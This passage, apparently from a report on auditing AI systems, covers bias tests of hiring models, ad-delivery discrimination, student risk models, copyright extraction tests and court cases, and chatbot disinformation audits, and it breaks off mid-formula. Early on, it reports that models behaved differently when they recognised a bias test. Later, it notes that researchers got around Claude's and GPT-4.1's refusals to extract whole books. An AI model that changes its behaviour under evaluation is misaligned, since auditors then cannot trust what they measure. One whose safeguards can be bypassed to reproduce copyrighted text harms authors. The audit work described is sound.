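The study also shows how audits can produce misleading results. In rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 of a place on average, about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first could mistake the effect of order for racial bias.

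Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. Rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black candidates' scores by 0.32 points relative to white candidates' scores, but the two groups' names had appeared on different applications in that part of the experiment. When the names appeared on the same applications, the effect was 0.01 points.

A model may also give different answers if the test is obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one application under names that suggested different races, and the models declared a tie every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models usually answered that it was a test for bias. But they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a preference.

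To disguise the test, the researchers mixed strong and weak applications and balanced the names across them. The models then described the request as a bias test only 2% of the time, and they stopped declaring ties. Auditors therefore have to consider whether a model behaves differently when tested, even if its developer has done nothing to mislead them.

### Interviews and salaries

Whether an audit finds bias can also depend on which decision the auditor measures. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, took 2,484 résumés and made 12 versions of each, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They had five models estimate a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men than for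 women.

Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested preferred women for interviews. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different models, so they don't show that the same system favours women for interviews and men for pay. But Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues, which found that some groups did better when models compared candidates for a job and worse when models set their salaries.

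The men's and women's résumés in the salary study differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns. Men's versions had words such as "technical" and women's had words such as "understanding", because people often describe men and women this way. Keita and colleagues used 300 résumés to measure the two effects separately. Masculine wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations they tested. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

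Bundling several cues makes a test more realistic, but an auditor who doesn't also vary them separately can't tell which one mattered.

### Who sees an advertisement

A biased hiring tool can only reject people who apply. An advertising platform can prevent people from learning about the job at all.

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience and a budget. The platform then determines which members of that audience see the ad, a stage researchers call "ad delivery". Each time it has space to fill, it holds an automated auction that takes into account advertisers' bids and Facebook's prediction of how relevant each ad is to the user.

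Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) showed in *Discrimination through optimization* that ad delivery could produce very unequal audiences even when the advertiser didn't ask for them. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads and gave the ads they compared the same target audience. The audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber job ads, 85% female for supermarket cashier ads, and 75% Black for taxi job ads.

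Ad budget was part of the cause. When the researchers ran identical ads with different budgets, the campaigns with the smallest budgets reached audiences that were more than 55% male, and those with the largest reached audiences that were less than 45% male. Advertisers compete harder for some users, so an ad with a small budget may not win the auctions to reach those users.

Facebook's predictions also affected who saw an ad. Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still showed the two sets of ads to different audiences. Viewers could not have been reacting to the pictures, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the pictures automatically.

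Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe only their own ads, not job or housing ads in general. Facebook could also have replied that more men than women are qualified for lumber work.

### Jobs with the same qualifications

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) describes a test designed to rule out that reply. The researchers advertised pairs of real jobs that required similar qualifications but had different workforces. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women. The others were for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller.

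The researchers ran both ads in a pair at the same time, with the same target audience and budget. If more men than women were online that day, or if other advertisers were bidding heavily for women, this would affect both ads equally. The researchers could therefore attribute a difference in who saw the two ads to the platform's choices.

Facebook reported how many men and women saw each ad, but LinkedIn did not, so the researchers used public voter records from North Carolina, which list each voter's name, sex and county. They uploaded men's names from half of the counties and women's names from the other half. They could then tell a viewer's sex from the county where the ad was seen. In some tests they swapped the halves to check that geography wasn't causing the result.

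On Facebook, the audiences differed significantly in all nine tests, and the differences matched the makeup of the existing workforces. On LinkedIn, only one test in nine crossed the threshold for significance, by a narrow margin.

The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence of fairness than it may seem. In one test, the Domino's ad had 241 views by men and 233 by women, and the Instacart ad had 194 by men and 232 by women. Women made up 49% of the Domino's audience and 54% of the Instacart audience. The margin of error on that difference is about 6.5 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a real gap of several points. LinkedIn also hid the location of 31% to 44% of the views in this group of tests.

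Men and women who are equally qualified for a job may not be equally interested in it, and Facebook may have predicted, perhaps correctly, that women were more likely to click on the Instacart ad. Imana and colleagues argue that such a prediction might not be a legal defence, because US employment law makes an exception for qualifications but not for predicted clicks.

They also checked whether the advertiser's instructions caused the gaps. In their main tests, they had asked Facebook to find people likely to apply. When they instead asked it to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of three tests for each kind of job.

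The experiments cost nearly $5,000 in advertising and took several months of work. Because the researchers couldn't see users' profiles or browsing, they couldn't measure whether equally qualified men and women had the same chance of seeing an ad.

### Colleges with similar entry requirements

The same team adapted the method to race in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024). They paired ads for three for-profit colleges with ads for three public ones. All six colleges offered part-time online degrees and accepted about half of their applicants or more. Black students made up 25% of enrolment at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public colleges. Some research has linked for-profit colleges to higher loan defaults and lower earnings.

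Facebook's owner, Meta, doesn't report viewers' race, so the researchers again inferred it from location. When the ads used neutral pictures of campuses or logos, Meta showed the for-profit ad to a more heavily Black audience in all six tests, and the difference was significant in five.

The gap grew when the ads used pictures of students from the colleges' own advertising, rising from 7 to 11 percentage points in one pair. But this second comparison also reflected the colleges' choice of pictures, since the for-profit colleges more often pictured Black students and the public colleges more often pictured white students.

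Black users might have been more familiar with the for-profit colleges, some of which have been accused of targeting minorities in their recruitment. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing colleges that weren't local to the audience, but an outsider can't eliminate it. They considered the results under the US doctrine of disparate impact, which is based on outcomes and leaves the platform to justify them.

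### Later tests in Europe and on Google

Other groups have found similar patterns outside the United States. Imana and colleagues (2021) note that AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, replicated the Facebook findings with European users in 2020. The human rights group Global Witness later paid to advertise real vacancies on Facebook with neutral pictures and wording, and again found that the audience was skewed by sex. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has since ruled that Meta discriminated by sex in showing job ads, according to a Dutch lawyer interviewed in October 2026 in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*.

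Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, studied real ads instead of test ads. A US state agency was using Google Search to advertise help for small businesses, and wanted to reach men and women equally. The agency ran two campaigns that differed only in the goal it chose for Google to maximise. Men accounted for 55.0% of views when the goal was clicks on the ad, and 48.6% when it was further clicks on the agency's website.

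Those percentages leave out everyone whose sex Google could not infer. Corpus and Koenecke cite research suggesting that these users are more likely to be poor or non-binary, so they may be among the people the agency most wanted to reach. The researchers couldn't isolate the cause of the gap with only an advertiser's access, but they suggest that Google may have favoured men in the first campaign because men clicked on the ad more often.

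### What real records add

A paired test uses invented applicants, so nobody can check whether the system was right about them. Real records show what happened.

Centennial College in Ontario uses a model to predict which new students are unlikely to complete their programmes, so that advisers can offer them help. For *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines*, McConvey, Das and colleagues (2026) obtained the model's design documents and 102,353 student records from 2011 to 2019. They built a replica of the model, trained it on the earlier records and tested it on 15,461 later students whose outcomes they knew.

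The records let the auditors follow a gap from the original data, through the model, to the categories that advisers see. The college puts the 23% of students with the lowest predicted chance of success in a "high risk" group and the next 27% in a "medium risk" group. Among students who did not complete their programmes, 74% of the men and 63% of the women were in the high-risk group. The medium-risk group could include both a student with a 41% predicted chance of success and one with nearly 80%. An auditor who looked only at the model's scores would not have seen the effects of these cut-offs.

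The audit still has gaps. The replica may differ from the model in use. The college's definition of failure includes students who transferred elsewhere, even if they did well. McConvey and colleagues had no data on what staff did with the predictions, so they couldn't tell whether advisers corrected the model's mistakes or whether their help worked.

The records also did not include race or disability, so the audit could not test for bias on either. Other studies suggest that such models make different errors for different racial groups. Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* (2025) reports that they wrongly predict failure more often for Black and Hispanic students. In a study described by Education Week (2024), models wrongly predicted success for 65% of white students who did not earn a degree, but for only about a third of Black students who did not.

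Outsiders could not have done this audit without the college's cooperation. According to *This is not a data problem* (2024), an earlier study of the same college, the college shared few details about the model's accuracy. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona, also relied on the agency's help. Some institutions can't provide full access, such as the colleges described in *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which buy their models from a vendor and can't see why a student received a particular score.

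### When fairness measures disagree

A model like Centennial's can mistakenly flag a student who would have been fine, which wastes an adviser's time and may make the student feel that she doesn't belong. It can also miss a student who needs help.

The table below applies McConvey and colleagues' completion and error rates for domestic students to 1,000 women and 1,000 men. The counts are approximate, but they reproduce the paper's accuracy rates of 84% for women and 81% for men.

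| | 1,000 women | 1,000 men |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the programme | 730 | 590 |
| Completed, but the model predicted failure | 73 (10% of those who completed) | 100 (17%) |
| Did not complete | 270 | 410 |
| Did not complete, but the model predicted success | 86 (32% of those who did not complete) | 94 (23%) |
| Total predicted successes | 743 | 584 |
| Share of predicted successes that were wrong | 12% | 16% |

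The model is worse for women if the main concern is missing people who need help, because it misses 32% of the women who don't complete, compared with 23% of the men who don't. It is worse for men if the main concern is needless flags, and its predictions of success are also less reliable for men.

Better engineering can't always remove this conflict. Let b be the share of a group that completes, m the share of non-completers the model misses, and f the share of completers it wrongly flags. The share of predicted successes that turn out to be wrong is then

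m(1 − b) ÷ [m(1 − b) + (1 − f)b]

Suppose the college adjusted the model so that, for both sexes, it missed 25% of the students who would not complete (m) and wrongly flagged 10% of those who would (f). With completion rates (b) of 73% for women and 59% for men, 9% of predicted successes would be wrong for women and 16% for men. Equal error rates make predictions of success less reliable for one group whenever the two groups complete at different rates and the model misses some of the students who won't complete. The same arithmetic underlies the dispute over COMPAS.

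A measure can also improve without anyone being better off. Under a legal settlement, Meta built a system that adjusts the delivery of housing ads, and later extended it to job and credit ads. The system compares each group's share of an ad's views with that group's share of all ad views by the target audience. Suppose men and women each account for half of the target audience's ad views, and an ad reaches 6,000 men and 4,000 women, once each. The measured gap is 10 percentage points. If the ad instead reached 3,500 of each, the gap would be zero, but 500 fewer women would see it.

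In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the same ads with and without Meta's system for reducing discrimination. With the system, the measured gap between groups shrank, but the ads reached fewer people for the same money. The official measure counts views instead of people, so Meta could improve its results by showing an ad repeatedly to the same women. When the researchers instead divided the budget between separate campaigns for each group, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

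## Tests and court evidence for copied and unlicensed material

Authors who suspect an AI company of taking their work may be asking any of four questions, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does an output copy the work? | Black-box access and a copy of the work |
| Does the model store the work? | Grey-box or white-box access |
| Was the work in the training data? | Documentation access |
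| Was the use unlawful? | A court |

A positive result can answer the first three questions together. If a model without internet access writes out ten pages of a novel, it must have been trained on those pages and stored them in some form. An auditor learns much less from a negative result, because the model may store the whole novel but refuse to reproduce it.

Internet access matters because many chatbots search the web before they answer, and may copy what they find there. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, sued Google over answers from its Gemini chatbot, and alleged that Google had also trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles. Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, gave his view of the case on 3 November 2026. He saw no evidence that Google had used the articles for training, according to the court's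 press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). In the full text, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he presumes that the chatbot did use them to answer questions, and he thinks such use can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. His opinion is not binding, and the judges had yet to rule, according to EconoTimes' *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026).

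### How an extraction test works

An extraction test checks whether a model will reproduce a particular text. The version in *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works like this:

1. The auditor gives the model the first sentence or two of a book and asks it to continue word for word.
2. If the continuation roughly matches the book, she keeps asking for more, without supplying any more of the text.
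3. Software lines up the output with the book and finds runs of identical words in the same order.
4. It joins runs that only a few words separate, then discards every passage with fewer than 100 matching words.

The result is a simple fraction:

share recovered = words in long matching passages ÷ words in the book

The software discards short matches because they are weak evidence of copying. A model that writes "two cups on the table" may be copying a novel or just writing ordinary English. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Tokens are the words and parts of words that language models read and write.

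A model is much less likely to reproduce a long passage by coincidence than a short one. Even if a text were so predictable that the model gave each correct next token a probability of 90%, it would write 50 correct tokens in a row only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰), and most prose is far less predictable.

The auditor also has to keep the passage she is testing for out of her prompt, since a chatbot can repeat text from a prompt even if the book wasn't in its training data. She should run a negative control by repeating the test on a book that can't have been in the training data, such as one published after training ended, and count any match as a false alarm.

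### What open-weight models store

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an auditor can read the probability it gives to each token instead of waiting for it to generate text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 such models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They picked 100 of the books at random. The other 100 included popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

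The researchers moved through each book about ten characters at a time. At each position they gave the model 50 tokens of the book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token, p₂ is the probability of the second given the first, and so on. They counted a passage as extractable if p was at least 0.1%, or one in 1,000 attempts. To reach that threshold, a model has to assign the correct tokens an average probability of about 87%.

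For each of three models, the table shows how much of two books was in passages the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 91% | 75% | 43% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25% | 15% | 4% |
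| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

All three models had Books3 in their training data, so a book's presence there doesn't determine how much of it a model stores. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B stored about 96% of *Harry Potter*. When the researchers gave it only "Mr. and Mrs. D", it wrote out nearly the whole 304-page book. The researchers could control how the model chose its words, which users of a commercial chatbot mostly cannot.

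Most of the models stored little or nothing of most of the books. Only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B. A company that cites this average and an author who cites *Harry Potter* can therefore both be right about the same model. But copyright law deals with particular works, so the average is little help in judging any one author's claim. Cooper and colleagues argue that this variation makes class actions, in which a few authors sue on behalf of many, a poor fit for claims about memorisation.

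As negative controls, they also tested four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. The only extractable passages they found were copyright notices and popular quotations. In one of these novels, no other passage reached a trillionth of the 0.1% threshold.

The second control used Phi 4, a model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. When tested on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it could complete only famous quotations that appear in the book, including one from the King James Bible. It had probably learned these from other sources. An extraction test can therefore show that a passage was in the training data, but not which copy it came from. That can matter in court if the developer had a licence for one copy and pirated another.

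An extraction test may fail only because the auditor gave the model too little text to start from. The share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B rose from 12.5% with 50-token openings to nearly 80% with 800-token openings.

### What commercial models will reproduce

Ahmed and colleagues had only black-box access to the four commercial models they tested in August and September 2025. They tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States. They chose most of the books because Llama 3.1 70B had stored large parts of them, so their results don't represent books in general. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

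| Model | Share recovered | Longest matching passage | Cost of requesting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok continued the opening when asked. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to get around their safeguards. The table isn't a ranking, because the researchers used different settings for each model and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text.

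Claude reproduced more than 94% of three other books: George Orwell's *1984*, which is still in copyright in the United States, and *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are not. Most of the experiments on books in copyright recovered 10% or less. Grok reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that was still about 3,700 words. As a negative control, the researchers tried a novel from July 2025, and none of the models could continue its opening.

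GPT-4.1 refused to continue *Harry Potter* after the first chapter, so its low score doesn't show that it stored less of the book. A black-box auditor can't tell whether a model hasn't stored the second chapter or is refusing to reproduce it.

Word matching also misses looser copying. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, although it wrote scenes with the book's characters and plot. Copyright can cover close imitation as well as exact copying, so a score of zero doesn't rule out infringement.

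The researchers told the four developers about their findings in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended.

### A disputed test from 2026

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported much more copying. Its researchers trained three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, further on one author's books. They then gave the models detailed plot summaries of passages from other books and asked them to write those passages in the author's style. By their measure, the models reproduced as much as 85–90% of a book.

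Cooper argues this measure is invalid. It counted matches of only five words and combined them across 100 attempts at each passage. The summaries also supplied names, events and sometimes exact phrases, which a capable model could reassemble into a match without having stored the book. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the study reported coverage of 20% to 51%, but no single output matched more than 20 consecutive words of its passage.

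The study also had no negative control with books the models had never seen. Its researchers did test models given extra training on artificial stories instead of real books, and reported almost no extraction. But by the study's own measure, GPT-4o reproduced 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale* in that test.

Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, of up to about 460 words, are genuine. Cooper also co-wrote both of the extraction studies above, so the criticism is partly a defence of a rival method. But the main objection doesn't depend on who makes it, because anyone can check that a five-word match is weak evidence. The criticism also matters in practice, because Cooper published it after people involved in copyright lawsuits, or considering them, asked about citing the study.

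All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier. The results show that some commercial models at that time could reproduce whole books, but they don't measure how much current models would reproduce.

### Membership inference

Auditors use membership inference to try to determine whether a text was in the training data, even if the model doesn't reproduce it. In a typical test, an auditor with grey-box access measures how well the model predicts each token in the text. If the predictions are better than some threshold, she flags the text as probable training data.

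However, a model may also predict a text well because it is full of clichés, follows a standard format or quotes well-known sources. To find out how often this misleads the test, the auditor needs a set of similar texts that she knows the model has never seen:

false-positive rate = unseen texts flagged ÷ unseen texts tested

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 works with a method that correctly flags 30% of the works that were in the training data and wrongly flags 1% of those that were not.

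| Works actually in the training data | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 | 30 | 99 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 90 | 23% |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 50 | 3% |

The publisher doesn't know which row applies, so it can't tell how likely any one flag is to be right. It might still be able to show that the developer used some of its works. If the false-positive rate is 1%, chance alone would produce about 100 flags, so 400 would be very strong evidence that at least some of the works were in the training data. But if the rate is 4%, the publisher should expect about 400 flags even if the developer used none of its works.

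These tests depend heavily on their comparison texts, and auditors rarely have good ones. Books published after the model was trained are certain to be unseen, but they mention newer events and use newer expressions, so a test that separates old books from new ones may be detecting their age. Unpublished manuscripts avoid this problem but may differ from published books in quality or editing. If the comparison texts are unlike the disputed works, a 1% false-positive rate on those texts is weak evidence of the rate on the disputed works.

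Publishers can prepare better evidence for works they have not yet released. Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 meaningless sentences by the same random process, hides one on its website and keeps the other 999 secret. If a later model had not trained on the published sentence, there would be only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would predict that sentence better than all the others. The secret sentences are a fair comparison because the publisher chose which one to use at random. But a positive result shows only that the developer's data included the page with the sentence, and the method can't help with works already in circulation.

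### Court-ordered access to logs and data

A lawsuit can give both sides access to documents that outside auditors rarely get. In December 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft and included examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get them. The examples showed that the model could copy articles, but not how often it did so for ordinary users.

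Records of real conversations can help to show how often ChatGPT reproduces articles. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. If one conversation in a million reproduces an article, a random sample of 20 million should contain about 20 examples. If the sample contained none, the news organisations could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1 in 6.7 million.

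That calculation assumes that the surviving logs resemble the missing ones. In July 2026 the *Times* and other news organisations asked the judge to penalise OpenAI, Law360 reported in *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They accused the company of deleting conversation logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content. A search of the training data would be far more direct evidence than membership inference.

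The lawsuit has also brought out internal messages about what the developer expected to happen to publishers, which no test of a model could have revealed. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". This is relevant to fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, because courts consider whether a copy harms the market for the original.

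The US government has since sided with OpenAI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in early November 2026 the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial. The publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works, so testing them all with a 1% false-positive rate could produce up to 108,000 false flags.

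### Anthropic's pirated books

Documentation mattered even more in the case that three authors brought against Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in 2024. The judge ruled in 2025 that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. The company settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of those books by July.

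To prove piracy, the authors who sued Anthropic needed the company's own records of where its files came from. An extraction test could not have proved it, because Claude's output would be the same whether Anthropic had bought a book or downloaded it illegally.

Ahmed and colleagues note that neither these authors nor those who sued Meta gave the courts convincing evidence that the models could reproduce their books. Researchers later extracted nearly all of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which shows that Claude could reproduce a book even though the courts had seen no convincing evidence of this. But it doesn't show that Claude could have reproduced the plaintiffs' books.

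The court gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the administrators expected to send the first payments, about 70% of each award, in the week of 23 November.

### Rulings on whether a model contains a copy

Two German rulings went further than the Anthropic case by treating a model's memory of a work as itself a copy. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. In November 2025 a Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop using the lyrics, provide information about their use and pay damages (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). The court rejected a separate claim that ChatGPT had wrongly attributed altered lyrics to the songwriters.

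The evidence was an extraction test. According to SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), very simple prompts could produce the complete lyrics of well-known songs. According to PwC's *LG München*, the judges compared these outputs with the lyrics in the training data and decided that the texts were too long and complex to match by chance. They concluded that the model contained the lyrics, without having to find them in its weights.

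OpenAI relied on an EU exception that lets people copy works to analyse them automatically. The court held that the exception covered temporary copying for analysis, not lasting copies inside a model, according to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rather than the users who wrote the prompts.

In July 2026 the same court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, whose AI generates music. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* notes that both sides agreed Suno had trained a version of its model on the six songs at issue. The judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music in an altered and imperfect form (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). They ordered Suno to stop storing the songs in the model's parameters, so the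 company may have to retrain or withdraw the model.

The court also considered US law, because Suno had trained the model in the United States. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* reports that the court distinguished the rulings in favour of Anthropic and Meta because those companies' models had not reproduced the original works for users. Extraction evidence can therefore affect both whether training counts as fair use and whether an individual output infringes copyright.

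Neither German ruling is final. In August 2026 OpenAI's appeal was before a higher court in Munich and Suno could still appeal, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). Courts elsewhere may disagree. In November 2025 a UK court ruled, in the picture agency Getty's case against the developer Stability AI, that an image-generating model was not an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on.

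In both GEMA cases, the works were known to be in the training data. Most rights holders first have to find out whether a developer used their work.

### The EU's training-data summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Under the template the European Commission published in July 2025, the level of detail depends on where the data came from.

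| Source of the data | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Their names and links |
| Smaller public datasets | A general description |
| Content licensed from rights holders | Whether it used any, and whether this was text, images or another type |
| Other private datasets | Their names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages its own software collected from the web | A description and a list of the top 10% of websites by amount of content |
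| Users' data and AI-generated data | A general description |

Small companies can list fewer websites. None of these categories requires the title of a book or the address of an article.

A novelist could learn something from the summary if it named a dataset she could search. But the template defines a "large" dataset as one with more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. Books3 has about 20 billion tokens, assuming an average of 100,000 per book. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text, Books3 would be only 0.2% of it, and the developer could include it in a general description without naming it.

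A news publisher that found its website on the list would know that the developer had collected something from the site, but not which articles. If the website wasn't on the list, the developer might still have copied it, because the list leaves out up to 90% of the sites. The developer could also have copied the publisher's articles from another site that had reposted them.

The Act's preamble says the summary should be broad rather than technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets. It also says the EU's AI Office should check whether developers have met their obligations, but should not assess the training data work by work. The summary can help rights holders decide which companies to question, but it will rarely show whether a developer used a particular work.

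Authors in the Anthropic case have a more useful record, a searchable list of covered books on the settlement's website. But the list includes only books that Anthropic took from pirate libraries and that met the settlement's other conditions, so an author whose book is missing still can't tell whether Anthropic used it.

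## Repeated questions and simulated accounts: measuring disinformation

An auditor can check for copying by comparing the output with the original, but to check for disinformation she first needs someone to establish what is true. She also has to decide which part of the problem to measure, because each part needs different access.

| What the auditor measures | Example | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
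| False statements by a chatbot | Does it give voters the wrong registration deadline? | Black-box access and a list of correct answers |
| Promotion by a platform | To which users does it recommend a false video, and how often? | Simulated accounts, or records of what real users saw |
| A coordinated campaign | Did one organisation run the thousand accounts that posted the video? | Usually the platform's own records about those accounts |

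A finding on one row is weak evidence about the others. A chatbot may repeat a false claim that nobody planted, and a platform may recommend a propagandist's video only because people enjoy watching it. Vadlamani and colleagues list outside researchers and civil society groups as black-box auditors, so these groups mostly can't investigate the last row.

### How a fixed-question audit works

In June 2026 Russia shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery, and accounts aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, made a test question out of the false claim, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. An audit built on such questions goes like this:

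1. The auditor chooses the questions and writes down the correct answers before she sees any replies.
2. She words each question in several ways. A neutral version might be "Who shelled the monastery?" and a leading version "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" A hostile version asks the chatbot to write an article blaming Ukraine.
3. She sends each prompt in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Ideally she sends it several times, because chatbots often answer the same prompt differently.
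4. Graders compare the replies with the correct answers, and she reports the share that failed.

NPR asked six chatbots the same 30 questions, based on false claims that China, Iran or Russia had promoted since December 2025. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. NPR also tested four search engines and judged that the first page of results failed in 18 of 120 cases.

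Google objected that the queries were "rare". The failure rate can be accurate for those queries without showing how often ordinary users get such answers. Measuring that would require the company's logs, as it would for the copied newspaper articles.

Answers also change over time. Fortune (2025) reports that a team led by Sarah Cen asked chatbots the same questions repeatedly during the 2024 US election and collected 16 million answers. After Kamala Harris took over Joe Biden's campaign, the chatbots associated Biden less with almost every adjective except "incompetent". The researchers could not tell whether the news caused the change.

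### The European broadcasters' study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest audits of this kind, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries chose 30 questions from people's real searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" In May and June 2025, they asked the free versions of four AI assistants these questions in 14 languages. Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one.

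The journalists checked answers for problems with accuracy, sources, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster. They counted a factual problem as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, a figure that includes all these kinds of problems and not only false statements. Problems with sources were the most common, such as an assistant citing an article that did not support its claim.

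| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant problem with sources | Significant problem with factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini did by far the worst overall, yet it had the lowest rate of significant factual errors. (The last column leaves out misquotations, which the journalists graded separately.)

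The broadcasters began each prompt with a request to use their own reporting where possible, and those that normally block AI assistants from their websites lifted the blocks. Ordinary users don't write prompts like that, and the request may have affected how the assistants cited sources. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, since they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. Grading the answers blind made journalists less likely to favour one assistant, but they could still have graded all four too harshly.

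The number of answers makes the study look more precise than it is, because all 2,709 answers respond to the same 30 questions. If one question is difficult, many of the answers to it will fail together. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of answers by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

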